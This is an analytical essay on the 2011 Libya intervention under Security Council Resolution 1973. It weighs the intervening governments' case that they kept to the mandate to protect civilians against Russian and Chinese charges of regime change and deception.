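# Libya 2011: the dispute over Resolution 1973 and trust in Security Council authorizations of force

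## The Security Council, Resolution 1973 and the events of 2011

On 17 March 2011 the United Nations Security Council authorized member states to use force in Libya, where the government of Muammar Gaddafi (spelled Qadhafi in UN documents) was fighting an uprising against his 42-year rule. The stated purpose was to protect civilians. A coalition began air strikes two days later, and NATO took command at the end of the month. By late October Libyan rebels held the capital and Gaddafi was dead.

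France, the United Kingdom and the United States led the intervention. Governments and scholars still disagree about whether the intervening governments kept to the resolution's purpose of protecting civilians or used the authorization to bring about regime change, meaning the removal of a government by outside pressure or force. They also disagree about whether Libya is the reason Russia and China later vetoed resolutions on Syria, and whether the Council can still agree to authorize force.

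### How the Council authorizes force

The Security Council has fifteen members. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. States that join the UN agree that the Council acts on their behalf in matters of peace and security, and that they will carry out its decisions.

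A Security Council resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Permanent members' power to block a resolution is called the veto. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' background guide *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, by August 2026 Russia (including the Soviet Union) had blocked 162 resolutions and the United States had used its veto 95 times. Neither France nor the United Kingdom has cast a veto since 1989.

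A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. The resolution then passes if nine other members support it, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. Article 27 of the Charter calls for the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which could be read literally as requiring all five to vote in favour, but the practice of allowing abstentions is well settled. In 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2504 with only one permanent member voting in favour, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on Council procedure. This complicates the Libyan dispute, because a permanent member that abstained can later say that it never endorsed the measure, while its critics can reply that it could have vetoed it.

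The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Its members must first determine, under Article 39, that a situation amounts to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then covers measures without armed force, such as arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes, and Article 42 covers force by air, sea or land. Before turning to force, the Council must consider Article 41 measures inadequate, but it need not try them first if it thinks they "would be inadequate".

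The Charter's drafters expected the Council to have troops on call. Article 43 commits states to negotiate special agreements placing forces at the Council's disposal. No state has ever concluded one, according to the UN's *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, so the Council has no army and relies on states that volunteer forces. An authorization here means a Council decision permitting named or willing states to use force for a stated purpose. The Council's standard phrase for granting that permission is "all necessary measures". An authorization's mandate consists of its purpose, the means it permits and the limits it sets.

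The Council had authorized states to use force before Libya, though seldom. Dire Tladi's *Security Council, the use of force and regime change* lists Korea in 1950, Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and Somalia in 1992. Tladi was legal adviser to South Africa's UN mission in 2011 and 2012, when South Africa sat on the Council, so he saw the Libyan resolutions from the inside. His article reviews a worry that international lawyers had raised long before Libya. They feared that the Council, once it had voted, might have little control over volunteer states, which bring their own aircraft, commanders and interests. Among the lawyers Tladi discusses, Niels Blokker looks at whether an authorization has a narrow objective, a time limit and a duty to report back in full. Erika de Wet argues that the Council must keep overall control, because otherwise individual states end up deciding how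 and when to use force in everybody's name.

Mandate creep is the widening of an operation's aims or means beyond what those who permitted it thought they were permitting. An operation can therefore, in principle, keep to the words of a resolution and still go further than some of the states that let it pass had expected. Much of the argument over Libya is about this difference between the resolution's wording and what those states expected.

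### The responsibility to protect

The principle of the responsibility to protect also influenced the Libyan votes. In the 1990s outside powers failed to prevent mass killing in Rwanda and the Balkans, and NATO then intervened in Kosovo in a way that many critics called a violation of the ban on using force. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked member states how they could respect sovereignty and still respond to another Rwanda. A commission set up by the Canadian government answered in 2001 with a report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, and world leaders endorsed a narrower version of its principle at a UN summit in 2005.

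In the version UN members adopted, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help it do so. If peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" in that duty, members said they were prepared to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case. The text, reproduced in the UN's *About the Responsibility to Protect*, is a political commitment and gives no state a right to use force on its own, so the Council must still authorize it. The principle weakened the old objection that a government's treatment of its own people is nobody else's business. It also leaves room for action without host-state consent, meaning the agreement of the government of the country where force will be used.

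### From the Benghazi protests to Resolution 1973

In February 2011, after the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, Libyans protested in Benghazi, the main city of the east, and security forces killed dozens of them within days, according to a NATO chronology. The protests spread. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Libya* (2014) describes interviews with medical staff who had treated demonstrators, mostly for head and chest wounds, from which the commission inferred an intention to kill. Doctors in Tripoli, the capital, told the commission that more than 200 bodies had reached the morgues on 20 and 21 February. The report also records killings by the government's opponents from the first weeks. Rebels reportedly shot more than a dozen captured soldiers in the back of the head around 22 February. By the end of the month the protests had turned into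 an armed conflict, according to the commission's earlier report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry to investigate all alleged violations* (2012).

The Council first responded with measures short of force. On 26 February it unanimously adopted Resolution 1970 under Article 41. The resolution imposed an arms embargo, a travel ban and an asset freeze on members of Gaddafi's family and senior officials, and referred the situation to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Russia, China, India and Brazil all voted for it. Libya's own delegate, who by then had turned against Gaddafi, welcomed the court referral and appealed to army officers to side with the people (United Nations, *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime*, 2011).

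Gaddafi's forces kept fighting and recovered ground. On 12 March the Arab League, the regional organization of Arab states, met in Cairo and asked the Council to impose a no-fly zone on Libyan military aircraft and to set up safe havens in areas under bombardment. PBS NewsHour's *Arab League Backs No-Fly Zone in Libya* (2011) reported that only Syria and Algeria, of the League's 22 members, did not back the call. The request mattered a great deal because it came from Libya's neighbours and not from Western governments. The League's UN observer sent the resolution to the Council in *Letter dated 14 March 2011 from the Permanent Observer* (Mahmassani, 2011). The resolution was cautious, describing the no-fly zone and safe havens as precautionary and restating in its preamble the League's commitment to reject all forms of foreign intervention in Libya. It also declared that the Libyan authorities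 had forfeited all legitimacy, so both sides of the later dispute can find support in it.

By 17 March government troops were approaching Benghazi. Alain Juppé, the French foreign minister, came to New York to introduce a new draft and told the Council that it had perhaps only hours left. The Council adopted it that evening as Resolution 1973, with ten votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1973 (2011)* (2011), the official voting record, lists the ten as Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, France, Gabon, Lebanon, Nigeria, Portugal, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed without a veto if any two of the three African members had also abstained. Commentary usually focuses on the decisions of Russia and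 China not to veto.

The Council demanded a ceasefire, banned flights in Libyan airspace and tightened the sanctions of Resolution 1970. Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 authorized states to take all necessary measures to protect civilians under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. States acting under this authorization had to inform the Secretary-General immediately of what they were doing. The resolution had no end date, so the authorization would remain in force until the Council voted to withdraw it. The preamble mentioned the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their own population, but no such responsibility of other states.

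The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) summarizes the reasons the abstaining ambassadors gave at the meeting. Vitaly Churkin of Russia complained that nobody had answered his questions about how states would enforce the resolution, which states would do it, and what the limits of engagement would be. Li Baodong of China also said his questions had gone unanswered, but explained that China had held back its veto out of regard for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. India objected to acting on so little clear information, and Brazil thought that paragraph 4 went beyond what the Arab League had asked for. Peter Wittig of Germany foresaw a long war and kept German forces out of it. Although he abstained, he was the bluntest speaker about the Council's intention, which he said was to tell Gaddafi and his associates that their time was over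 and they must give up power at once. Susan Rice of the United States said the purpose was to protect Libyan civilians.

### The campaign and the end of the authorization

French aircraft struck first, on 19 March, hitting mechanized forces heading for Benghazi, according to a history of the air campaign from NDU Press (2014). The United States led the coalition for the first twelve days, outside NATO's command, while NATO took over in stages. NATO's *Operation Unified Protector Final Mission Stats* (2011) dates the alliance's arms embargo from 23 March, its no-fly zone from 25 March and its strikes to protect civilians from 31 March, when it assumed sole command. Two weeks later, in Berlin, foreign ministers from NATO and partner states agreed to continue the operation until attacks on civilians had ended, Gaddafi's forces had returned to their bases and aid could move freely.

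The campaign lasted beyond the spring of 2011, and NATO and partner aircraft eventually flew more than 26,500 sorties. Over 9,700 were strike sorties, a category that includes flights on which the crew released no weapons. Libyan rebels did the fighting on the ground, where NATO had no troops under its command. The rebels entered Tripoli in August, and the city fell around the 22nd or 23rd, depending on the source.

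On 16 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2009, which set up a UN support mission in Libya and, according to NATO, reaffirmed the mandate to protect civilians. Russia and China therefore voted for a text that left the authorization in force, although the campaign was months old and they were by then criticizing it.

The Council split less than three weeks later, on 4 October, when it voted on a European draft condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters and raising the possibility of sanctions under Article 41. Nine members voted in favour, enough to pass it without a veto, but Russia and China vetoed it. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. Churkin told the Council that Syria could not be considered apart from the Libyan experience, while Rice called the suggestion that the draft was about Libya a ruse, as the United Nations' *Security Council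 Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011) records.

On 20 October, near the end of the war, fighters from Misrata captured Gaddafi outside Sirte, his last stronghold. He was wounded but alive, and he died in their custody. The commission of inquiry repeatedly asked for the autopsy report but never received it. Its own pathologist could not determine the cause of death from photographs, so the commission did not rule on whether the fighters had killed him unlawfully.

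A week after Gaddafi's death, the Security Council voted unanimously to end the authorization it had given in March. The Council's *Resolution 2016 (2011)* (2011) terminated the provisions of Resolution 1973 on the protection of civilians and the no-fly zone, effective at one minute to midnight, Libyan time, on 31 October 2011. Libya's new authorities had wanted the NATO mission to stay at least until the end of the year for security reasons, according to VOA's *UN Security Council Votes to End NATO Libya Mission* (2011).

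## The intervening governments' case that the campaign stayed within the mandate

The governments that bombed Libya argue that they used force to protect civilians, and that they could do so only by breaking the army attacking those civilians. By their account, Gaddafi fell because he no longer had an army to keep him in power. They said openly that they wanted him gone, but they never claimed that the Council had authorized them to overthrow him, and they maintain that the bombing was not meant to do so.

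### What the sponsors said when the Council voted

According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the ambassadors who voted for Resolution 1973 stressed that its sole objective was to protect civilians. Nawaf Salam of Lebanon, which helped draft the text, promised that it would not lead to the occupation of even an inch of Libyan territory. Rice said that Libyans should decide their country's future. Colombia's ambassador called the resolution's purpose essentially humanitarian.

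At the same meeting, Salam, Mark Lyall Grant of the United Kingdom and the Colombian ambassador also said that Gaddafi's government had lost its legitimacy. Juppé linked the vote to the revolutions then spreading across North Africa and spoke of the Council ensuring that democracy prevailed.

*Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016), the fullest scholarly defence of the campaign, emphasizes these speeches. Jeangène Vilmer, then a policy adviser at the French foreign ministry, concludes that most Council members openly wanted regime change and that Russia later only pretended to be surprised. He is right that the hostility to Gaddafi was obvious to everyone in the room. But his evidence includes a speech by Germany, which abstained, and one by Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose ambassador he quotes only on Libyans' "aspiration to peace and democracy". His conclusion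 also goes further than the intervening governments did. Within days, they themselves distinguished between wanting a government gone and claiming permission to remove it by force.

In the House of Commons on 21 March, the British prime minister, David Cameron, said in *PM statement to the House on Libya* that the resolution "explicitly does not provide legal authority" for removing Gaddafi by military means. He said Britain would use sanctions to push Gaddafi out. President Barack Obama (2011) took the same position a week later in *President Obama’s Speech on Libya*. He said that trying to overthrow Gaddafi by force would splinter the coalition, and that the United States would probably have to send in troops or risk killing many civilians from the air. Regime change in Iraq, he said, had taken eight years and nearly a trillion dollars. The United States would instead help the opposition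 and deny Gaddafi arms and cash.

### Why protecting civilians meant attacking the army

The defence starts with the killing by the Libyan state, which had fired on demonstrators, ignored Resolution 1970 and sent an army towards Benghazi, a city of nearly 700,000 people. Gaddafi had publicly promised to hunt down his opponents house by house and without mercy. William Hague, the British foreign secretary in 2011, defended taking those threats seriously in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), a transcript from its inquiry into the intervention. He said that nobody could know what would have happened in Benghazi, but that it would have been "a tremendous gamble" to assume that Gaddafi's troops could take the city without hurting many people.

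Liam Fox, the former defence secretary, accepted in evidence to the committee that Gaddafi might have been bluffing. John Baron, an MP on the committee, had heard evidence that the threat was aimed at "the bearded ones", meaning jihadists. Fox himself quoted Gaddafi as promising no mercy for "those who fight". So the evidence that Gaddafi threatened armed rebels is firmer than the evidence that he threatened everyone in Benghazi. But Fox also recalled doctors, lawyers and bakers there taking up weapons with no training, and it is hard to see how an attacking army would have told fighters from other residents.

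The intervening governments also argued that Gaddafi could not be trusted to keep a ceasefire. Before the bombing began, Cameron, Obama and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had told him to stop attacking civilians, halt the advance on Benghazi, withdraw from three other towns, restore water, electricity and gas, and let aid in. None of these terms required him to resign. He announced a ceasefire, but according to Cameron his tanks kept moving on Benghazi and his forces stepped up their attacks on Misrata, a rebel-held city in the west. The governments concluded that civilians would be safe only once his forces could no longer attack. Even Jeangène Vilmer, who doubts that Gaddafi would have kept any bargain, accepts that the interveners could have tried harder to negotiate a transition after the bombing started.

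This reasoning extended the campaign from tanks outside Benghazi to targets in Tripoli. Crispin Blunt, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Hague why the bombing had not stopped once Gaddafi's forces had retreated from Benghazi. Hague replied that they would have counter-attacked as soon as they could, and that a war in Libya's empty spaces can swing quickly, as it did in the Second World War. There was also heavy fighting at Misrata and near the Tunisian border, so confining the army to one part of the country would not have protected people elsewhere. Blunt asked whether this meant judging the forces by their potential rather than their actions, and Hague agreed that potential counted. Fox described a shift from a no-fly zone to a "no-drive zone", and then to constant attacks on command posts across the country.

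By Hague's reasoning, a military unit was a legitimate target if it could attack civilians later, so nearly every part of the Libyan army was a target for as long as it kept working. A government fighting a civil war is unlikely to survive that. The campaign's defenders can admit this, because they need to show only that the strikes served to protect civilians, and that the intervening governments foresaw and welcomed Gaddafi's fall but did not bomb to bring it about.

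They make a similar argument about Gaddafi himself. Fox said that Britain did not target individuals, and that it hit Gaddafi's residence in Tripoli because it was also a command centre. If regime leaders happened to be inside such places, he said, "that was their tough luck". Jeangène Vilmer adds that command centres are priority targets in any war. He questions some of the last strikes, though, because the loyalists may by then have been too weak to threaten anyone, and especially NATO's attack of 20 October on vehicles fleeing Sirte, which led to Gaddafi's capture by the rebels. But he thinks this casts doubt only on particular strikes, not on the whole campaign.

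The governments' last argument is that the rebels, not foreign combat troops, fought the war on the ground and took Tripoli, so Libyans rather than NATO overthrew the government. *The Civil War in Libya* quotes Obama's boast after Gaddafi's death that the United States had achieved its objectives without "a single U.S. service member on the ground".

Fox made this harder to maintain when he returned to the committee the following month. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) he said that Britain had "mentoring teams on the ground", and that it had carried out the resolution through air power and by helping the rebels organize better. He also recalled a proposal to consider partitioning Libya as an alternative to "a full-scale move towards Tripoli, as happened". He had preferred to spend time strengthening the rebels in the east while using other methods, such as sanctions,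 to bring the regime to its senses. The rebels were openly fighting to overthrow Gaddafi, with air cover and advice from governments that deny having had that purpose.

### The joint article of April 2011

On 15 April 2011 Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy set out their position in a joint article in newspapers including the *Times* of London and *Le Figaro*. The White House published the text as *Libya's Pathway to Peace*, and the British government published an almost identical version as *Joint article on Libya*. Both sides of the dispute quote the article.

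The leaders wrote that their duty under Resolution 1973 was to protect civilians, adding, "It is not to remove Qaddafi by force." In the next sentence they called it impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. They argued that a man who had tried to massacre his own people could not be part of a future government, and that if he stayed, Libya would become a pariah, a failed state and a haven for extremists. They also said that he had promised terrorist attacks on civilian ships and airliners, and that the towns that had held out against him would face "a fearful vengeance".

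Of these reasons, only the fear of vengeance is directly about protecting Libyan civilians from attack. The others are reasons for wanting Libya to have a different government.

The leaders then set terms for ending the violence. Gaddafi's forces had to pull back from the cities they were besieging, including Ajdabiya, Misrata and Zintan, and return to barracks. Foreign ministers from NATO and its partners had agreed on similar terms in Berlin that week. But the leaders went beyond the ministers' conditions by adding that "so long as Qaddafi is in power, NATO must maintain its operations", both to keep civilians protected and to build up the pressure on the regime. They also said that Gaddafi had to "go and go for good" for the transition to succeed. On this wording, the operation would have continued even if he had met every military term.

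Shackle (2011), in *Obama, Sarkozy and Cameron*, a report for the *New Statesman*, called the article the first explicit statement that the leaders were seeking regime change. That is slightly inaccurate, because Obama had embraced the goal in his March speech while promising to pursue it by non-military means. The April article was new in linking Gaddafi's departure to the end of the military operation. Garamone, in *Leaders describe path to peace in Libya*, a report for the American forces' news service, wrote that NATO would continue until Gaddafi left power, and also that the military mission had not changed.

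Both of Garamone's statements can be true if the danger to civilians would last until Gaddafi left. Fox defended the article with this argument when Blunt pressed him on it before the Foreign Affairs Committee. "Regime change was never the objective," he said, but it had become clear that Gaddafi himself was a threat to civilians. Fox thought it would have been politically acceptable if Gaddafi had stopped attacking them and offered a peaceful transition of power, but this would still have required Gaddafi to give up power.

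Unlike Fox, who denies that the governments planned to remove Gaddafi, Jeangène Vilmer openly defends regime change. He treats it as one of the "necessary measures" the Council had authorized, a last means of protecting civilians from a government that would not stop attacking them. He challenges critics to explain how anyone could have protected Libyans without toppling the man who threatened them, and he notes that Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, also believed the campaign had kept to the mandate.

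Both defences depend on the factual claim that Libyan civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi ruled. Obama made a milder version of this claim in March, when he said that Libya would "remain dangerous" until Gaddafi stepped down. If the claim is true, an operation to protect civilians could not safely end before he left, and the article is consistent. But if a ceasefire or settlement could have kept civilians safe with Gaddafi still in power, the three leaders had tied a military operation to a goal that, by their own account, the Council had not authorized them to achieve by force.

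### Praise, criticism and regret

NATO's leaders treated the outcome as proof that they had been right. Almendron's *NATO's Success in Libya* reproduces an article that Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, and Admiral James Stavridis, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, wrote as the operation was ending. They credited NATO with saving tens of thousands of lives but did not explain how they arrived at that figure. They pointed out that four Arab states had taken part, and that allies other than the United States had struck 90 per cent of more than 6,000 targets. In their view, demonstrable need, regional support and a sound legal basis had justified the intervention. Cameron had given Parliament almost the same three reasons in March.

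In 2012, Daalder and Stavridis called Libya a "model intervention" in *Foreign Affairs*. *A Model Intervention?*, a chapter in an academic book on NATO, quotes the phrase but is more sceptical, and the political scientist Alan Kuperman countered that Libya was "a model of failure". Daalder and Stavridis's praise does little to settle whether the campaign stayed within the mandate, because their three conditions all concern the decision to intervene. A campaign can have a sound legal basis on its first day and exceed it later.

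Some sympathetic writers were more careful. Mulcaire (2014) had helped lead foreign volunteers who assisted rebel councils during the war. In *Libya*, a review of Christopher Chivvis's history of the campaign, he agreed that the campaign had met its original objectives, but thought that few other crises would offer such easy conditions: flat open desert, an isolated dictator and a rebellion with at least nominally unified leaders. He also wrote that NATO had to avoid "too-blatant violations of its mandate", which suggests that he thought it had committed less blatant ones.

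In November 2016 the British government rejected the Foreign Affairs Committee's conclusion, published that September, that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change by military means" (The Week, *MPs attack David Cameron over rise of Islamic State in Libya*). The government wrote that Gaddafi had "the means and motivation" to carry out his threats, and that striking military sites after he failed to implement a ceasefire was "entirely appropriate" (IBTimes, *UK intervention in Libya 'saved lives and weakened Isis' says government response*, 2016). A Foreign Office spokesperson said that Britain had stayed within the mandate throughout (Hirst, *Government Hits Back At Criticisms Of Libya Campaign*).

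The weak point in the government's reply is its account of when the policy changed. The government wrote that its objective had always been clear, to protect civilians and promote stability in Libya, and that its thinking moved on to regime change only in June 2011, once Gaddafi's government had "lost all legitimacy". Wired-GOV's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) summarizes the reply and includes the committee's rejoinder that Cameron had called in April for a future without Gaddafi. The June date is even harder to reconcile with the record of the Council meeting in March, when Lyall Grant told the Council that the regime had lost its legitimacy. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Fox's evidence, given ten months earlier, that there was never a plan for regime change. For the committee, Blunt did accept that a desire to protect civilians had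 driven British policy at the start.

The leaders' regrets are about what came afterwards. Hague told the committee that he would take the same decision again, although not everything had turned out "to our satisfaction, to put it mildly". Cameron reportedly refused to give evidence. Jeangène Vilmer quotes Obama as saying that intervening had been "the right thing to do", but that failing to plan for the day after was probably the worst mistake of his presidency. The aftermath went badly partly because the rebels' leaders did not want foreign peacekeepers. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office told the committee that Britain had analysed the likely transition before intervening, and had led an international team to Libya in May and June 2011 to assess its needs. Fox, however, remembered that it was still unclear that summer what Libya would look like after the war. In April, the three leaders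 had made Gaddafi's departure a condition for ending the operation, so they had had months to prepare for it.

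## The Russian and Chinese case that the mandate was broken

Russia and China accept that the Council authorized force in Libya. They say they allowed a limited measure to stop attacks on civilians, which the intervening governments then used to help one side win a civil war. Neither had protected Gaddafi in the Council before Resolution 1973, and both had voted for Resolution 1970 in February.

In December 2011, Churkin said that in the good old days a no-fly zone "meant nobody is flying", but that it now meant "free-wheeling bombing" of any target the bombers chose, including television stations. According to Global Issues' *Security Council Remains Grounded by Political Manipulation* (2011), he was also alarmed at how freely some of his colleagues interpreted resolutions to suit themselves. Two months earlier, while explaining Russia's first veto on Syria, he had said that the demand for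 a ceasefire had turned into a full civil war, and the arms embargo into a naval blockade of western Libya that stopped even humanitarian goods. *From Libya to Syria*, Ahlin's legal article on the mandate, quotes these remarks.

Vladimir Putin, Russia's prime minister in 2011, called the campaign "a crude violation of the UN Resolution". The charge also has support in Britain, one of the countries that led the campaign. *Russia's attitude over Syria is significantly affected by West's deception over Libya* (London, 2013) sets Putin's remark beside the judgement of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that the resolution had been "contorted out of all recognition".

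There is plenty of evidence that the intervening governments took sides. According to a 2013 article on Common Dreams, Britain, France, the United States and some Arab governments trained the rebels in Libya, armed them and gave them real-time tactical intelligence. Tladi cites a June 2011 press report that France had sent the rebels weapons. Micah Zenko, an American security analyst, argues that air strikes and rebel advances had reduced the threat to towns within the first ten days. After that, he says, NATO gave close air support to advancing rebels and attacked government troops who were retreating and had abandoned their vehicles. Hague answered that retreating troops would have come back, but that reasoning would justify attacking one army until it collapsed, which is what Russia and China object to.

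### Russia: Medvedev's abstention and Putin's crusade

Russian diplomats raised their doubts before the vote. On 14 March, after a closed Council meeting, Churkin told reporters that the Council could not quickly authorize a no-fly zone without knowing whose air forces would enforce it and how. He said that pressing for speed without answering such questions was "just beating the air", according to The Moscow Times' *Details Sought on Libya No-Fly Plan* (2011). The questions went to Britain, France and Lebanon, which were leading the push for a resolution.

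The draft they then circulated already contained the wording that was later disputed. Two days before the vote, TradeArabia reported that the draft authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and that this could allow military action beyond a no-fly zone. Lyall Grant expected the Council to go through the text paragraph by paragraph the next day.

In his speech on 17 March, as New Statesman printed it, Churkin explained Russia's position and warned that the draft now included provisions that could open the door to large-scale military intervention. He complained that the draft had kept changing during the talks and had gone beyond what the Arab League first proposed. He added that Russia had earlier pressed for a resolution calling only for a ceasefire, which could have saved many lives.

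Russia thought the text very dangerous and could have vetoed it, but abstained because Dmitry Medvedev, then president, decided that it should. On 21 March Putin publicly compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade and complained that it allowed everything. Within hours, Medvedev called talk of crusades unacceptable. He said that he did not think the resolution was wrong and had consciously decided not to veto it, and that it would be wrong for Russia to claim now that it had not known what it was doing.

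The Jerusalem Post described this as the most public difference yet between Medvedev and Putin, ahead of the 2012 presidential election. Russia also dismissed its ambassador to Libya, Vladimir Chamov, and Carnegie Endowment (2011) saw these episodes as signs of a continuing argument over foreign policy within the Russian political elite. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later said that most of his colleagues thought Putin still made the real decisions in Moscow. He cited the Libyan abstention as one of the few cases in which Medvedev had shown some independence.

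Medvedev and Putin disagreed about the resolution, so it is difficult to say how Russia understood it in March 2011. Medvedev thought it acceptable and took responsibility for it. Putin thought from the beginning that it was a bad resolution that allowed everything, which is hard to reconcile with his later charge that it was crudely violated. Since he returned to the presidency in 2012, the official Russian account has been closer to his view than to Medvedev's.

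Russia's tone hardened quickly, even under Medvedev. On 22 March, three days into the bombing, the Russian defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, called for a ceasefire when Gates visited Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Serdyukov Seeks Libya Cease-Fire* (2011). Gates told reporters that some people in Russia seemed to believe Gaddafi's lies about civilian casualties. On 10 May, in a Council debate on protecting civilians in armed conflict, Churkin said the NATO-led campaign was itself causing civilian casualties and that any use of force in Libya had to comply strictly with Resolution 1973.

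Yet at the end of May Medvedev joined the other leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, in declaring at their summit that Gaddafi had lost all legitimacy and must go. By then Russia was openly calling for the outcome the intervening governments wanted. It objected to achieving that outcome by bombing, which is a narrower complaint than Putin's language suggests.

### China: deference to the region and a rule against regime change

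China's position changed less, and none of its leaders publicly attacked the abstention as Putin had attacked Russia's. Russia had sold arms to Gaddafi's government, whereas China's main stake in Libya was in construction projects and the people working on them. China had evacuated more than 35,000 of its citizens by early March.

Li Baodong chaired the meeting of 17 March as the Council's president for that month, and he spoke last. He said that China always opposed the use of force when peaceful means had not been exhausted, and that it had "serious difficulty" with the resolution but had let it pass in deference to the Arab League and the African Union. In the United Nations summary of his speech, Churkin gave no comparable reason for Russia's decision not to use its veto.

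That deference suggests that China thought it was tolerating only limited action. The Arab League's request had been cautious. The African Union had condemned the violence and set up a high-level committee on Libya, but had not asked for airstrikes. China could fairly say that a seven-month air campaign ending in Gaddafi's overthrow went well beyond what either organization had wanted.

China could not claim, though, that the resolution itself stayed within the Arab League's request, because Brazil had objected at the meeting Li chaired that it went further. Any Chinese diplomat reading paragraph 4 would have seen that it authorized force separately from the flight ban.

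In the May debate Li was blunter than Churkin. He said that the Libyan resolutions were originally meant to end violence and protect civilians, that China opposed any arbitrary interpretation of them, and that nobody should attempt regime change or take part in a civil war in the name of protecting civilians. He spoke less than four weeks after Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy published their article tying the end of NATO's operation to Gaddafi's departure.

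Li's rule would apply to any country and reflects China's general opposition to outside interference in states' internal affairs. Russian officials usually objected to specific NATO actions, such as bombing a television station or stopping ships. The two complaints still reinforced each other. Xi Jinping made his first foreign trip as China's president to Moscow in March 2013, and Common Dreams lists the two governments' shared anger over Libya as a minor reason for their renewed closeness.

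### Whether the sponsors deceived them

Charles Kupchan, of the Council on Foreign Relations, said in 2013 that the turn to regime change had made the Russians and Chinese "feel that they were deceived". Whether they were deceived is a separate question, and the word can cover quite different conduct. The sponsors lied if they knowingly misrepresented their plans to win the abstentions. If they told no lies but used haste, loose wording and the Arab League's request to make a veto too damaging, they outmanoeuvred Russia and China. If Moscow and Beijing saw that the text could permit a much larger war and let it pass anyway, they took a known risk.

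London makes the accusation of lying most directly. He writes that the United States, Britain and France persuaded Russia and China not to veto the resolution by presenting it as a limited humanitarian measure, with a no-fly zone and a few strikes on the forces threatening Benghazi. But he names no diplomat who gave or received such an assurance.

Gates is a better witness, because he served in Obama's cabinet, argued against the intervention and had little reason to flatter the Russians. In the Miller Center's *Robert Gates Oral History, interview 2*, recorded in 2022, he says he had supported limited military action to keep Gaddafi's ground troops out of Benghazi, but that the mission then shifted from saving lives there to regime change. He says the Russians would always argue that the Americans had "pulled a bait-and-switch on them". The Americans replied that the coalition was striking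 only command and control. Gates is scornful of this reply, because command and control meant "any place Gaddafi might be", or his generals.

His account is damaging to the intervening governments because he served in the American cabinet and still agrees with the Russians that the purpose changed. He also thinks the public explanation of the targeting concealed what the strikes were for. But he does not say that anyone misled Moscow before the vote on 17 March. He says the mission changed afterwards, and "bait-and-switch" is his summary of what the Russians would say.

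Gates also assured Serdyukov in Moscow that the coalition's actions were completely consistent with the resolution and that significant fighting should recede in the next few days, according to the U.S. Army's *Gates cites efforts to avoid civilian casualties in Libya*. The bombing went on until October. Gates may well have believed what he said, since he wanted a small operation and expected American aircraft to do less once they had destroyed Libya's air defences. He spoke five days after the vote, so his assurances cannot explain Russia's abstention. By then Russia could not undo the authorization, because France, Britain or the United States could veto any resolution ending it.

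Divisions within the Obama administration also make it unlikely that it had an agreed plan to overthrow Gaddafi and hid it from the Russians. New Lines Magazine's *How Obama Got Pulled Into Regime Change in Libya* describes advisers such as Rice, Ben Rhodes and Samantha Power pressing for action to protect Libyans, while Gates and Vice President Joe Biden resisted. Biden worried about the "decade after" as well as the day after.

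Sarkozy and Obama had both said publicly that Gaddafi must leave, Sarkozy in February and Obama on 3 March. A week before the vote, France also recognized the rebels' council as the legitimate representative of the Libyan people. The American Conservative's *The Libyan War for Regime Change* discusses Zenko's claim that regime change was the aim "from the very start" and adds that this aim was hard to miss. If both are right, the interveners were insincere about the purpose of the war, but they are unlikely to have deceived professional diplomats, who would have known of these public statements.

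Churkin's speech is also hard to reconcile with a lie. He and Li both complained that their questions had gone unanswered, so they had not been given false answers to them. A private promise to Medvedev or his foreign ministry remains possible, because most of the bargaining over a resolution never reaches the public record, as the lawyer Michael Wood points out in a passage Ahlin quotes. But such a promise would have had to satisfy Moscow while its own ambassador was telling the Council that he was not satisfied.

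A better case can be made that the sponsors outmanoeuvred Russia and China. Alain Juppé, the French foreign minister, pressed the Council to act quickly. Because the Arab League had requested action, a veto would have set Russia and China against the governments of the region. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, protested that the drafting had not followed the Council's usual practice. The wording was loose enough to support each side's view of what force it allowed, and diplomats sometimes choose such wording on purpose. Ahlin cites Michael Byers's study of Resolution 1441, the 2002 resolution that threatened Iraq with "serious consequences". Byers concluded that Council members had knowingly agreed to language that could support both sides' arguments. The United States and Britain later claimed that the resolution permitted their invasion, and Russia and France denied this.

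That history also weakens the Russian complaint. Less than a decade earlier, Russian diplomats had seen what Washington and London could do with an ambiguous resolution, and the Libyan draft was much more explicit about force. The process was hasty, but they had the crucial phrase for at least two days. Even news reports on the day of the vote mentioned that the measures could include air strikes on Libyan defences (Besheer, 2011, *UN Security Council to Vote on Libya No-Fly Zone Resolution*).

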